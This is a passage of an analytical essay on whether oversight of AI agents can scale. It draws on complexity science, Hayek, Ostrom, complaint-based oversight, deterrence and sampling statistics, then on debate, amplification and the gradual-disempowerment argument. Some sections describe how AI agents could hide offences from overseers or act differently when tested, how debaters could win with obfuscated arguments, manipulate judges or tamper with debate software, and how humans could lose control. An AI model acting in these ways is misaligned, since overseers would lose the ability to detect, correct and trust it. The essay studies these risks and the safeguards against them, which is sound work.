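Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam also prove a "sum rule": complexity added up over all scales equals the complexity of the components taken one at a time. With the same people, an organisation can therefore gain complexity at a large scale only by giving some up at a small one. They illustrate this with a leader who has two subordinates, each with two subordinates of their own. Suppose that each of these seven people makes three yes-or-no choices, or 21 bits in total. The organisation can spend those bits in different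 ways:

| How the seven people decide | Bits at scale 1 | Bits at each scale from 2 to 7 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone copies the leader on all three choices | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| Everyone copies the leader on one choice and makes two alone | 15 | 1 | 21 |
| Everyone decides alone | 21 | 0 | 21 |

A regulator that makes all its inspectors apply the same rule can act more forcefully on a nationwide problem but can no longer treat an unusual factory differently. But this tradeoff assumes a fixed set of components. Bar-Yam notes in *Complexity Rising* that population growth and new sources of energy allowed human societies to become more complex at every scale at once.

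The multi-scale law gives a necessary condition, so it can show that an arrangement must fail but not that one will succeed. An organisation may have enough complexity at every scale and still fail because it divides that complexity badly. *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (2019) gives the example of two pairs of friends who have to move two 200-pound couches. Each person can lift 100 pounds, but only friends can coordinate. If one member of each pair goes to each couch, neither couch moves, even though the four have enough strength in total. A bank regulator and a hospital regulator could be in the same position if one AI model serves both industries and they don't work together.

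Bar-Yam also makes the most direct objection to relying on hierarchy. In a strict hierarchy, two employees who need to coordinate must do so through a shared boss. The boss's instructions must reflect every effect that one part of the organisation has on another, so the organisation's coordinated behaviour can't be more complex than the boss can handle. Extra layers of management help when individual jobs become more varied, because each manager then supervises fewer people, but they don't help once the coordination itself exceeds what one person can manage. *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* extends the limit to any committee at the top. It adds that choosing the right action for each condition is harder than having enough actions available, since ten actions can be paired with ten conditions in 3,628,800 ways.

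Bar-Yam's own answer is that real organisations also rely on lateral links. His example is the food supply of a large city, which has thousands of shops and restaurants and a different transport problem for each kind of food. Suppliers and customers coordinate it by dealing with one another directly, whereas a central planner would have to cut it down to a few products in a few stores. Cities can likewise copy successful policies from each other without waiting for a national government to discover them.

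This is a good answer to the claim that complex societies can't coordinate, but a weaker one about oversight, which also requires somebody to understand what the system does. Bar-Yam accepts that nobody fully understands the collective behaviour of such a network. This hardly matters for food, because people notice within a day that the bread hasn't arrived and can buy it elsewhere. Coordination without understanding gives much less protection when damage takes years to appear or falls on people outside the network.

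### Knowledge that stays local

The economist Friedrich Hayek explained in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) why a network might do better than even a very able planner. Much economic knowledge is about particular times and places, such as knowing that a ship is half empty or a machine is idle, and the people who have it could not pass it all to a central office. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it. The price rises, and buyers use less tin without needing to know the cause.

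Bar-Yam observes that a market reduces all the interactions over a resource to one changing number, its value. The price summarises those interactions in far fewer bits, and anyone can read it in a second or two.

However, a price leaves out whatever nobody pays for. A factory's prices don't reflect the damage it does by polluting a river unless the law makes the factory bear the cost. Prices can also stop reflecting what goods are worth, as when two Amazon booksellers' software drove the price of a book above 23 million dollars. Markets therefore reduce the amount of oversight needed, but they do so within a framework of property, liability and competition law that somebody still has to oversee.

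The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage shared resources without a market or central control. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described irrigation systems in Spain and elsewhere in which farmers take water in turn. The farmer whose turn is next has a strong reason to check that the one before stops on time, and checking takes almost no extra effort because he is already waiting for water. Ostrom found that long-lived arrangements tended to have monitors who answered to the users, penalties that started small and rose with repeated offences, and inexpensive ways to settle disputes. The larger ones were nested, with small groups running their own channels and joining wider bodies to manage the canals that served them all.

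Nesting makes Ostrom's work relevant to scale, but she studied only resources within a single country that affected between 50 and 15,000 people. Most of those people depended heavily on the resource and could see what their neighbours were doing. A firm's ten thousand agents fall within that range, but it is hard to say which of them would play the part of the waiting farmer, since an agent loses nothing when another misbehaves unless someone has designed its task that way.

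The political scientist and anthropologist James Scott explained what goes wrong when a central authority works only from summaries. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he described German foresters who came to value woodland for its timber yield and replaced mixed forests with rows of a single species. The first generation of trees grew well, but the second did much worse because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and variety that kept the soil healthy. Their accounts left out these things, and yields stayed high for decades, so the foresters could not see the problem coming from their accounts.

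Norman and Bar-Yam (2016) help to define when Scott's objection applies. In *Special Operations Forces*, they argue that a hierarchy suits large-scale problems because it filters out detail on the way up, but suits small-scale problems badly because it loses details that local decisions need. On this view, an institution can work from summaries if it uses them for large-scale decisions and leaves the rest to people with local knowledge. This is a fair reply to much of Scott's evidence, but it doesn't cover a detail that looks local and turns out not to be, like the empty file in the AI Village that four agents took as proof of a contact list.

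### Waiting for complaints

Institutions can also leave much of the detection to the people a failure would hurt. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz made this argument in 1984 about the United States Congress, which many observers had accused of neglecting oversight of federal agencies. They distinguished two methods, which Magazinnik summarises in *Introduction to the American Political Process*. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing agencies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the standing to challenge decisions in court, then waits for them to complain.

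McCubbins and Schwartz expected legislators to prefer fire alarms. Interest groups do most of the monitoring, so legislators can spend their time on the problems that voters care about and take credit for fixing them. Apparent neglect could therefore be an efficient division of labour. The prospect of an alarm may also deter agencies from misconduct when nobody is watching.

Complaint-based oversight is attractive at large scale because the centre has to examine only the actions that people complain about. If one action in a million leads to a complaint, a billion actions produce a thousand complaints, which a modest office could handle. The workload still grows in proportion to the system, but it starts very small.

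*Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) reviews later theorists' findings on the motives of people who raise the alarm. Students complain about grades that are too low but not about ones that are too high. The economist Canice Prendergast showed that clients of a government office likewise complain when officials refuse a benefit, but seldom when officials grant one wrongly. Overseers who depend on complaints will therefore hear mostly about errors that hurt the person complaining.

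Some complainants also raise the alarm too often. In American appeals courts, a judge who dissents from colleagues in effect alerts the Supreme Court that they may have departed from its doctrine. Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec found that a judge with extreme views may dissent over departures too minor for the Supreme Court to bother with, until the Court stops paying attention. The problem gets worse with volume. Suppose a billion actions include 1,000 real failures. If people report every failure but also complain about one in every 100,000 sound actions, the office receives about 11,000 complaints, of which only one in eleven is justified. AI tools that make complaints easier to write could push that share much lower.

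Using their own model of elections, Cameron and Gordon find that a challenger's accusations against an incumbent can be very informative, but only if voters can verify them with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can dismiss them as fake. Trusted fact-checkers therefore become part of the alarm system, and someone has to fund and oversee them too.

An organisation may also influence the procedure used to oversee it. Magazinnik contrasts McCubbins and Schwartz with Rachel Potter, who argues that agencies respond strategically to the rules Congress makes for them and often have the advantage of moving first. An AI company that designs its own complaints process would have a similar advantage.

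Most of these difficulties have partial remedies, such as penalties for frivolous complaints or an independent body to receive them. A harder problem is that oversight that relies on complaints works only if somebody notices the harm. People refused a loan know they were refused, although they may not know why. If an AI agent deals only with other agents, or spreads a small loss over millions of customers, there may be no one with both the knowledge and the motive to complain.

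### Checks backed by penalties

An institution that can't check every action may still influence every action if people fear the checks it does make. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats an offence as an ordinary economic choice, in which people offend if they expect more utility from it than from using their time and resources in another way. An authority can therefore discourage an offence by making conviction more likely or the punishment worse.

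Someone who cares only about average gains and losses weighs the gain from an offence against the probability of conviction multiplied by the penalty. If an offence brings in 1,000 dollars and one offender in ten is caught, a fine just above 10,000 dollars removes the profit. If only one in a thousand is caught, the fine has to exceed a million dollars. In theory, the authority can therefore cut its detection rate a hundredfold and keep the same deterrent. In Becker's model, the cost of police and courts also rises with the number of offences they clear by conviction, so an effective threat saves money by leaving fewer offenders to convict.

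In practice, authorities can't keep making up for less detection with harsher punishment. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of conviction affects offending more than the punishment does. Offenders also can't lose more than they have. Suppose a company worth 1 billion dollars sells a product with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing 100 billion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 100 million dollars, but even if the company were certain to be convicted and fined everything it owns after the damage occurred, its expected penalty would be only 1 million. Deterrence is weakest for the largest disasters, unless the law also requires insurance or punishes risky conduct before any harm occurs.

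It is unclear whether an AI agent can be deterred. The company that deploys the agent can lose money, and its managers can lose their jobs or go to prison, so a government can deter them as it deters other businesses. But the agent owns nothing, and its developer can restart it after any punishment. Penalties could affect its choices only if training had made it respond to them. Such an agent would have reason to hide offences as well as to avoid committing them. Human offenders also hide offences, but a capable agent might be much better at it, and the authority would then misjudge the probability of detection used in the deterrence calculation.

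Taking away an agent's permissions after a bad decision is more reliable, because it works whether or not the agent cares. But it protects only against later offences, and only if someone detected the first.

### How much a sample can establish

Deterrence and quality control both rely on checking a random sample, and the statistics of sampling are unusually favourable to large systems. Suppose that a share *f* of all actions are failures. One random check then finds nothing wrong with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* checks all find nothing with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives

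*f* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After *n* clean checks, an inspector can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

The number of checks an inspector needs does not grow with the number of actions to be overseen, so the scaling exponent for this task is zero. With 3,000 clean checks, the inspector can put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000, whether the system has taken a million actions or a billion. If about 10% of a firm's changes contain a defect, a sample of 3,000 will usually show the rate to within about one percentage point, however many changes the firm makes. This is the strongest reason to think that some kinds of oversight can scale.

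A rate of 1 in 1,000 among a billion actions, however, is a million failures. If each failure is a misspelt name, the firm can probably live with that. If one of them could shut down a power grid, the inspector has to rule out far smaller numbers, and the advantage disappears:

| Failures to rule out among a billion actions | Clean random checks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | about 3,000 |
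| 1,000 | about 3 million |
| 10 | about 259 million |
| 1 | 950 million |

To be 95% sure of finding a single failure, the inspector has to check 95% of everything. The figures also assume that reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they miss half, the bound for a given number of checks doubles to about 6/*n*. The sample also has to represent the rest, which it won't do if agents can tell when someone is checking.

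Sampling can mislead people even about averages when a few events do most of the harm. *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* compares an ordinary bell curve with a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which extreme events are rare but far more likely than under a bell curve. The fat-tailed distribution can look calmer, because small fluctuations are less common and a sample may contain no extreme events. In the paper's example, 0.04% of events have a size of one million or more. These events add at least 400 to the average, but a random sample of 1,000 has about a two-thirds chance of missing them all. An inspector could take a careful sample, find nothing alarming and still be badly wrong about the average harm.

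Defenders of sampling reply that inspectors can choose which actions to check most closely. If only 10,000 of the billion actions could affect the power grid, inspectors can check all of those and sample the rest lightly. Banks and tax offices already concentrate their checks in this way. The approach is sound where people know which actions are dangerous and the system keeps those separate from ordinary ones. Both conditions depend on near-decomposability, so Perrow's objection applies again, because in an interactively complex system the action that starts a disaster may look like any other.

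### Institutions made of AI agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, applies these ideas directly to AI agents. They expect agents to trade and coordinate at a speed and scale beyond direct human oversight. They propose designing the markets where agents trade, and they classify these markets partly by how easily effects can pass into the human economy. A boundary that lets fewer effects through is a wall in Simon's sense. They also suggest using auctions to divide resources among agents, which relies on prices much as Hayek described.

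Telukunta and colleagues rely more on engineering than on markets. They argue that companies go wrong by governing agents at every scale with methods designed for ordinary automation. They recommend control theory for a single agent, with a target, feedback and limits, and the study of complex adaptive systems, such as markets and ecologies, for groups of agents. They recommend cybernetics for teams of people and agents, and the practices engineers use to keep large online services running for whole fleets.

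Experiments with language-model agents give a good reason for treating groups separately from individuals. Populations of 24 to 200 agents played repeated coordination games and developed shared conventions and collective biases that no individual agent had.

Telukunta and colleagues turn Ashby's law into a design requirement for teams. The variety that the human overseers can handle, multiplied by the gain from their tools and procedures, must at least equal the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. In principle, an auditor could use this requirement to find a company's oversight inadequate. In practice, the auditor would have to measure the variety of the agents' behaviour, which Telukunta and colleagues themselves describe as open-ended. They also borrow a device from the cyberneticist Stafford Beer, an emergency signal that bypasses the management hierarchy and goes straight to someone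 with authority. This signal works as a fire alarm inside the firm and has the same problem with false alarms.

Their most concrete proposal is to extend the "error budget". Engineers who run online services agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate over a period, and they slow down changes once they reach that limit. Telukunta and colleagues would apply the same rule to the quality of agents' decisions. Agents that made too many poor decisions would lose autonomy and could regain it as their record improved, rather like Ostrom's graduated penalties. A company could run such a scheme by sampling decisions, so it should work at almost any size for mistakes that happen often. But for a failure that happens once in a billion actions, the budget would give no warning, so the agents would have full autonomy when it occurred.

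Telukunta and colleagues also scored public evidence against their framework. They judged that 82% of documented agent failures in live use involved more than one of their four scales. None of 22 software tools fully covered the problems of interacting groups, and all 35 company deployments they scored fell in the lowest of five maturity bands. They devised the categories and did the scoring themselves, so the exact figures deserve little weight, and companies may have controls they don't publish. Still, the 82% figure suggests that failures often cross the boundaries between kinds of oversight, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to govern agents by dividing them into parts. The low maturity scores suggest that few companies have yet built the institutions this answer depends on.

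## The case that AI overseers get round the limit

In the capacity argument, the overseer is a person who takes in about ten bits a second. AI systems read far faster, and a firm can run as many copies as it can pay for. Some researchers therefore accept that human attention is the bottleneck and propose adding AI overseers.

The idea goes back to Ashby, who pointed out that people can build regulators with more capacity than their own. *The ECCO System*, a work that draws on his principles, explains that he thought of regulation as selection. On that view, a person who selects a good machine turns one small choice into a great many. But the person still has to choose well. Anyone can check a thermostat against a thermometer, but an official who appoints an AI system to judge work that nobody on the staff can follow has no comparable way to check it.

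Scalable oversight methods aim to let a weaker supervisor, usually with AI help, judge a stronger AI system. Of these methods, amplification and debate have the most developed theory. Suppose an AI system has written a 1,024-page report for a city, comparing a tram network with a bus network and recommending the trams. The responsible official has one afternoon to check it.

### Splitting the question

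In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed amplification, which splits a hard question into easier ones. To decide which network is better, the official asks which is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits into construction and maintenance, and construction splits again into what comparable projects cost and how this one differs. If every question splits into four, five rounds of splitting lead from questions about the whole report to questions about single pages. At each level, the official reads only four short answers and decides how to combine them.

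Doing all of this by hand would mean answering 1,365 questions, so the method uses training to avoid most of the work:

1. The official answers the simplest questions alone, and an AI assistant learns to imitate the answers.
2. Several copies of the assistant now handle the simple questions, so the official can combine their answers and settle slightly harder ones.
3. The assistant learns to give those harder answers directly, and the cycle repeats.

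As long as the official and several copies of the assistant do better together than one copy does alone, the assistant has something to learn from. If all goes well, it ends up approximating the conclusions that an enormous team of copies of the official would reach.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. The assistant learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while direct training used tens of millions of examples. However, a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiments did not test whether people can split real questions.

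Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, came closer to the official's problem. Their model, a version of GPT-3, summarised short passages of a book, then summarised batches of those summaries until only one was left. People judged the individual steps without having read the book. Having them read whole books first would have taken more than fifty times as long per judgement. For about 5% of books the final summary matched the quality of human ones, but the summaries often left out important details or missed the broader context. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land*, from a version trained only to imitate human examples, introduces a woman called Laura with advanced cancer and never explains who she is. Current models write much better summaries, so the more lasting results are probably the saving in human time and the evidence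 that a series of reasonable steps can still produce a summary that misses the larger story.

### Judging the one step in dispute

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems argue before a human judge, with one winning only if the other loses. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Suppose Alice defends the report's figure of 4 billion dollars for the trams, which is the sum of one entry on each page. Bob says the figure is wrong. Alice must then give separate totals for the first 512 pages and the last 512, and the official checks that they add up to 4 billion. If the overall figure is wrong, at least one of the two totals must be wrong, and Bob names it. Alice splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single page, which the official checks. By then the official has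 done ten additions and read one page out of 1,024. If Alice was honest throughout, that page has no error and Bob loses.

The same procedure can work without arithmetic. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large pull request. Bob claims that one function returns a wrong value. Alice traces the function step by step, Bob disputes one call to a software library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge only has to look up which version is running.

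Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to work out how far this could reach. They replaced the human with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If an AI system gives this judge an answer and evidence, it can settle questions whose answers are easy to check. Letting Bob respond allows the judge to settle questions one level harder, because Alice now needs a statement that survives every possible reply, and each further exchange adds another level. If the number of exchanges may also grow polynomially, optimal play lets the judge settle any question in PSPACE, the class of all problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

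A debate of 100 statements with two options at each turn could go in about 10^30 ways, and the right answer depends on that whole tree of possible arguments. The judge sees only one path through the tree, which is enough under optimal play because both debaters have already searched the rest. If a debater had a better reply at any point, he would have used it. Similarly, a novice can get a good idea of which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play and counting the score. But if a debater overlooks his best reply, the judge learns little about the branches he missed.

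Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could identify the digit from six randomly chosen pixels 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole image chose the six pixels between them, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater did not have to commit to a particular false digit in advance, which suggests that the rules of a debate matter as well as the debaters' skill.

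Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how little the judge needs to read. In their protocol, Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation and Bob names one step. The judge reads the number of that step, its result and its two inputs. For a calculation of *m* steps, this takes

log₂ *m* + 3 bits.

A calculation of about a million steps therefore requires 23 bits, which a person could absorb in two or three seconds at Zheng and Meister's rate. Doubling the length of the calculation adds one bit. To reliably find a single failure among a billion actions, random sampling would have to cover nearly all of them. If Bob can find the failure and name it, the judge needs only about 33 bits.

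### Debaters with limited effort

These results assume that Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power. Real systems don't, so a lie could win because refuting it would take too long. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved a version in which the honest debater needs little more effort than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements also stays fixed as the task grows. They had long legal contracts in mind, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and having experts read every draft is too expensive.

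The protocol allows for disagreement among people. Alice might predict that 75% of engineers would accept the estimate of tunnelling costs on page 300. If Bob challenges the prediction, the judge asks a panel of engineers, and Alice wins if the share who accept the estimate is close enough to 75%.

The proof makes three main assumptions: Alice can write out an argument that people could check in full if they had the time, both debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and small errors in those judgements don't have large effects on the conclusion. If an error of one percentage point can shift the probability of the conclusion by up to *K* points, the number of judgements needed grows with *K* squared. Even a fixed number can be large. With *K* equal to 1, the published protocol calls for about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. No city could afford a panel to make that many,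 though a tighter proof could probably reduce the number a great deal.

Writing everything out takes a lot of work, but it is required because shorter debates have a weakness that researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, and a quick test shows that it isn't. Alice then divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that each interval contains none. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would have to find a factor, which can be far harder than showing that one exists.

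Alice could defend a false conclusion about the trams in the same way, with 1,024 claims. One of them is false, but neither debater knows which. If Bob picks a claim at random, he finds the flaw in one debate out of 1,024. If he only insists that there must be a mistake somewhere, the official hears exactly what a dishonest critic would say about a sound report. The problem arose naturally in experiments where human debaters argued over physics questions. It also affects amplification, because a question can split into parts that the assistant cannot answer.

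In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. She gains in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she gets its direction right. In the last round, the human judge's answer shows how far off Bob was.

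If Alice splits her 1,024 claims into four groups, Bob can give each group a one-in-four chance of containing the false claim. Alice doesn't know where the false claim is either, so she will probably pick a group that doesn't contain it. Bob's estimate for that group is off by a quarter. After the next split his error is about a sixteenth, and after five rounds it is below a thousandth. Alice therefore earns almost nothing, while Bob can keep saying that her conclusion is false.

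Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average with comparable effort. An honest prover can also win if the AI system can answer all its own subclaims and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing, where ρ is a modest number. For example, ρ is 4 if a conclusion needs all four of its subclaims. A verdict that rests on many studies can be stable because a few flawed studies won't overturn it.

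The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is roughly 32 debates if ρ is 2. If ρ is 4, it is roughly 1,024, which is no better than choosing pages at random. More subclaims per round would leave more room for a stable argument, but each extra one multiplies the proven bound on Bob's effort by at least eight. "Comparable effort" therefore holds only when Alice makes few subclaims at a time.

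The protocol rejects correct arguments that are unstable. This is the safer way to fail, though the city might lose a good tram network. The guarantee also holds only on average across questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. Three of the co-authors found an error in how the first version of the theorem defined stability, and a revision in July 2026 fixed it.

### Values and forecasts

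Checking one page can settle a debate about costs, because costs can be added together, but no page can settle how much a shorter journey for 50,000 commuters should count against the loss of a bus stop that 200 elderly residents depend on. Christiano and colleagues accept that combining the answers to subquestions requires such value judgements, and hope that the assistant will learn them from the official. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise how the considerations balance and let the other attack any part of the summary. They are unsure whether this works when the considerations don't combine in a simple way, such as by addition.

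This objection limits what the methods can guarantee, but they can still be useful. An official without AI help would face the same choice between commuters and elderly residents, probably with worse information about both. The greater danger is that the assistant makes the choice unnoticed while answering a subquestion that looks technical, such as which discount rate to use for future maintenance.

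Forecasts raise a different difficulty, because an AI system might predict passenger numbers well from patterns it learned from hundreds of other cities, yet have no chain of reasoning for Bob to dispute. The city could wait to see whether the prediction comes true, but Christiano and colleagues say that evidence about a transit system takes ten years to arrive.

Alice can also cheat when her argument involves random events. In a simulation of future passenger numbers, she could choose a result from the best tenth of the plausible range every year. Each year would look reasonable, but the probability of ten such years in a row is one in ten billion. Irving and colleagues left this problem open in 2018. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a protocol that largely solves it by making both debaters contribute to every random draw, so that neither controls the outcome. People must still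 be able to confirm the probability at each step, so the protocol doesn't help with patterns that the system cannot put into words.

### Who checks the overseers

Debate protects the judge only if Bob really tries to expose Alice. The scoring rewards him for doing so, but Irving and colleagues describe several ways training could go wrong. Both debaters might become honest and lose the skill of spotting lies, so that one of them could start lying again. A very capable debater might manipulate the judge or tamper with the software that runs the debate. The debaters also need to be about equally strong. The easiest way to achieve this is to use two copies of one model, but they may miss the same flaws.

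Developers already rely on AI overseers without having solved these problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who says that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of a model to read another's output. The researcher adds that people were still reading the code one or two generations of models earlier. These staff may be unable to verify the system of oversight, let alone the work it covers. This is the most serious gap in the case for AI overseers, because Ashby's small selector gains nothing if the regulator it selects is ineffective.

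A partial answer is to plant known faults and see whether overseers find them. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues for "oversight red-teaming", in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage its experiments and checks whether the overseers catch it. The city could likewise alter twenty pages of the tram report and count how many changes Bob finds. Such tests are worth running because they measure performance directly, but they cover only the kinds of fault people think to plant. An overseer that can recognise a test may also behave differently when it isn't being tested.

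Practice is a long way behind the theory. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues reported that no frontier laboratory had been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. Some laboratories may use debate or amplification without saying so, but the oversight that laboratories do describe is simpler. Anthropic, for example, combines automatic reviews with limits on what goes into the agents, and people step in only for exceptions. An AI reviewer of this kind may catch many bugs, but the theorems about debate don't apply to it unless it has an opponent, a judge and a reward for winning.

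### One question, one judge

If the assumptions behind debate held, a judge at a firm that merges 30,000 changes a day could settle a dispute about every change in about 19 hours, at 23 bits each, compared with 7,000 hours for reading them all. But the theory assumes that somebody has already chosen the question to debate. In the AI Village, a debate about whether an agent should create an empty file would probably have found nothing wrong, although the file later misled four other agents. A single debate could in principle cover all 450 million pairs of changes made in a day, since Bob would only need to name the pair that conflicts. Someone at the firm would still have to think to ask about pairs and decide what counts as a conflict.

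The theory also treats human judgement as one source that applies the same standard throughout. In a large organisation, the safety and sales departments may judge the same step differently, and whoever picks the judges can influence the result. People may not judge live cases either. In the 2023 protocol, people give judgements during training, and afterwards the firm trusts Alice's output as long as Bob raises no objection. The proofs don't cover whether the firm keeps paying for new judgements as its work changes, or whether a manager with a deadline acts on Bob's objection.

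Christiano and colleagues say AI copies have an advantage over human teams because nobody has to manage the copies' incentives, politics or conflicting preferences. But the institution that employs the judge still has to manage these among its own staff.

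## The case that incentives and dependence are the real limit

Overseers could have enough staff, well-separated departments and honest AI assistants, and still leave a system uncorrected because they would lose too much by correcting it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose control of its civilisation in this way. In their scenario, firms, governments and individuals replace people with AI wherever AI does better, until people have little influence over economies, cultures and states and can't get it back, even though no AI system plots to seize power.

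### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think large institutions currently serve people fairly well for two reasons. People control institutions explicitly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people. A firm needs staff and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, so neither can neglect people beyond a certain point. Kulveit and colleagues call this second support implicit and think people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

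David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. He would worry less about a government of machines that still needed people than about a human government that didn't.

This dependence restrains institutions in ways that oversight would otherwise have to. An employer that treats its staff badly tends to lose them, even if no inspector visits. If AI takes over the jobs, that pressure disappears and deliberate oversight has to replace it. Explicit controls would then matter more, but they would also be weaker. A government that ignores an election today risks strikes and mutiny, while one with automated factories and an automated army risks much less.

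### Economy, culture and state

In the economy, people lose jobs to AI that is cheaper and faster. Economists often reply that people can always find work at some wage, because even a far more productive partner gains by leaving some tasks to others. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks that employing people could become more trouble than it is worth, just as few businesses would want to employ a twelve-year-old at a dollar an hour. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete first with teams of people and AI, and only later with AI agents working alone.

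As wages fall, ordinary people account for less of total spending, so firms have less reason to make what those people want. Living standards could still rise for a long time, because AI would make most goods cheap. Duvenaud expects the serious conflict to come later, when people and machines compete for scarce resources such as land or energy.

The spread of harmful customs has had a rough check, because groups they left poor or childless tended to shrink or copy their neighbours. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says rejected violence and sex. AI systems, however, could spread ideas that harm people without suffering the consequences themselves. They may also win people's loyalty. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and tried to retire an older model, GPT-4o, so many users protested that the company kept it available. Duvenaud grants that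 these users got what they wanted, but he expects similar attachments to lead people to campaign for AI systems to get more resources.

A state needs its citizens less when it can tax AI profits and use machines as officials, police and soldiers. Citizens also lose ways to disrupt it. In 2022, Canadian truckers who opposed a vaccine rule blocked the capital's streets for weeks, which they could not have done if the trucks had driven themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, defends the overall argument but doubts that taxation is the crucial link. He thinks governments listen mainly because people can rebel or refuse to work.

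The economy, culture and the state affect one another strongly, without Simon's thick walls between them, so failure in one makes the others harder to repair. A government might try to protect wages, but companies that profit from automation could spend those profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.

Tom Davidson, who has also studied AI-assisted coups, wrote the most detailed critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. In a later exchange with the paper's defenders, *Also very rough response*, he asked why the three areas wouldn't keep one another healthy, since they start out healthy. Feedback between them can amplify improvement as well as decline, so it doesn't explain why decline would begin. The case for decline therefore depends on the claim that institutions treat people worse once they no longer need them.

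### States that live on oil

The main historical evidence for that claim comes from rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than their citizens' work. An early reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete empirical claims and said the paper's discussion of rentier states was one of the few places it made them. Duvenaud compares Saudi Arabia, where rulers hand out comfortable posts but allow little political freedom, with Norway, where a strong democracy shares out the oil money.

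Some writers overstate this evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are fairly well off by world standards. They lack the power to remove their rulers, though, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Political scientists disagree about how much oil wealth harms democracy. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource income to make governments more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen then reanalysed the same data and found that the harmful effect appeared only from about 1980, after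 many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies.

Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that established institutions can survive a windfall. But it is an imperfect test, because the Norwegian government still relies heavily on people who work and pay tax. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates raise a different problem for the theory, because migrants do most of the private-sector work there yet have far fewer rights than citizens, whose labour the economy needs much less. Slave-owners also needed the people they enslaved, so being needed may keep people alive without giving them any say.

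Duvenaud also cites an argument by the political scientist Allan Dafoe that Prussia began educating its people in the eighteenth century because armies with muskets needed better-trained soldiers. If competition once forced rulers to invest in their subjects, it could later reward them for stopping. But Prussia's monarchy lasted more than a century after mass schooling began, so any path from military usefulness to political power was slow and indirect. The history makes the mechanism plausible but gives little idea of how strong it would be in a rich democracy.

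### Ten firms that would all rather keep reviewing

Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, the systems together could still gradually produce an outcome that nobody wants. An example with invented figures shows how this can happen without a tyrant or oil wealth.

Ten firms sell similar software, and each makes 10 million dollars in profit a year. AI agents write the software, and human engineers review it before release. A firm that drops the review saves 3 million dollars a year. Its unreviewed software also causes 10 million dollars of damage a year through outages and lost trust, but the damage is split equally among all ten firms, so the firm bears only 1 million.

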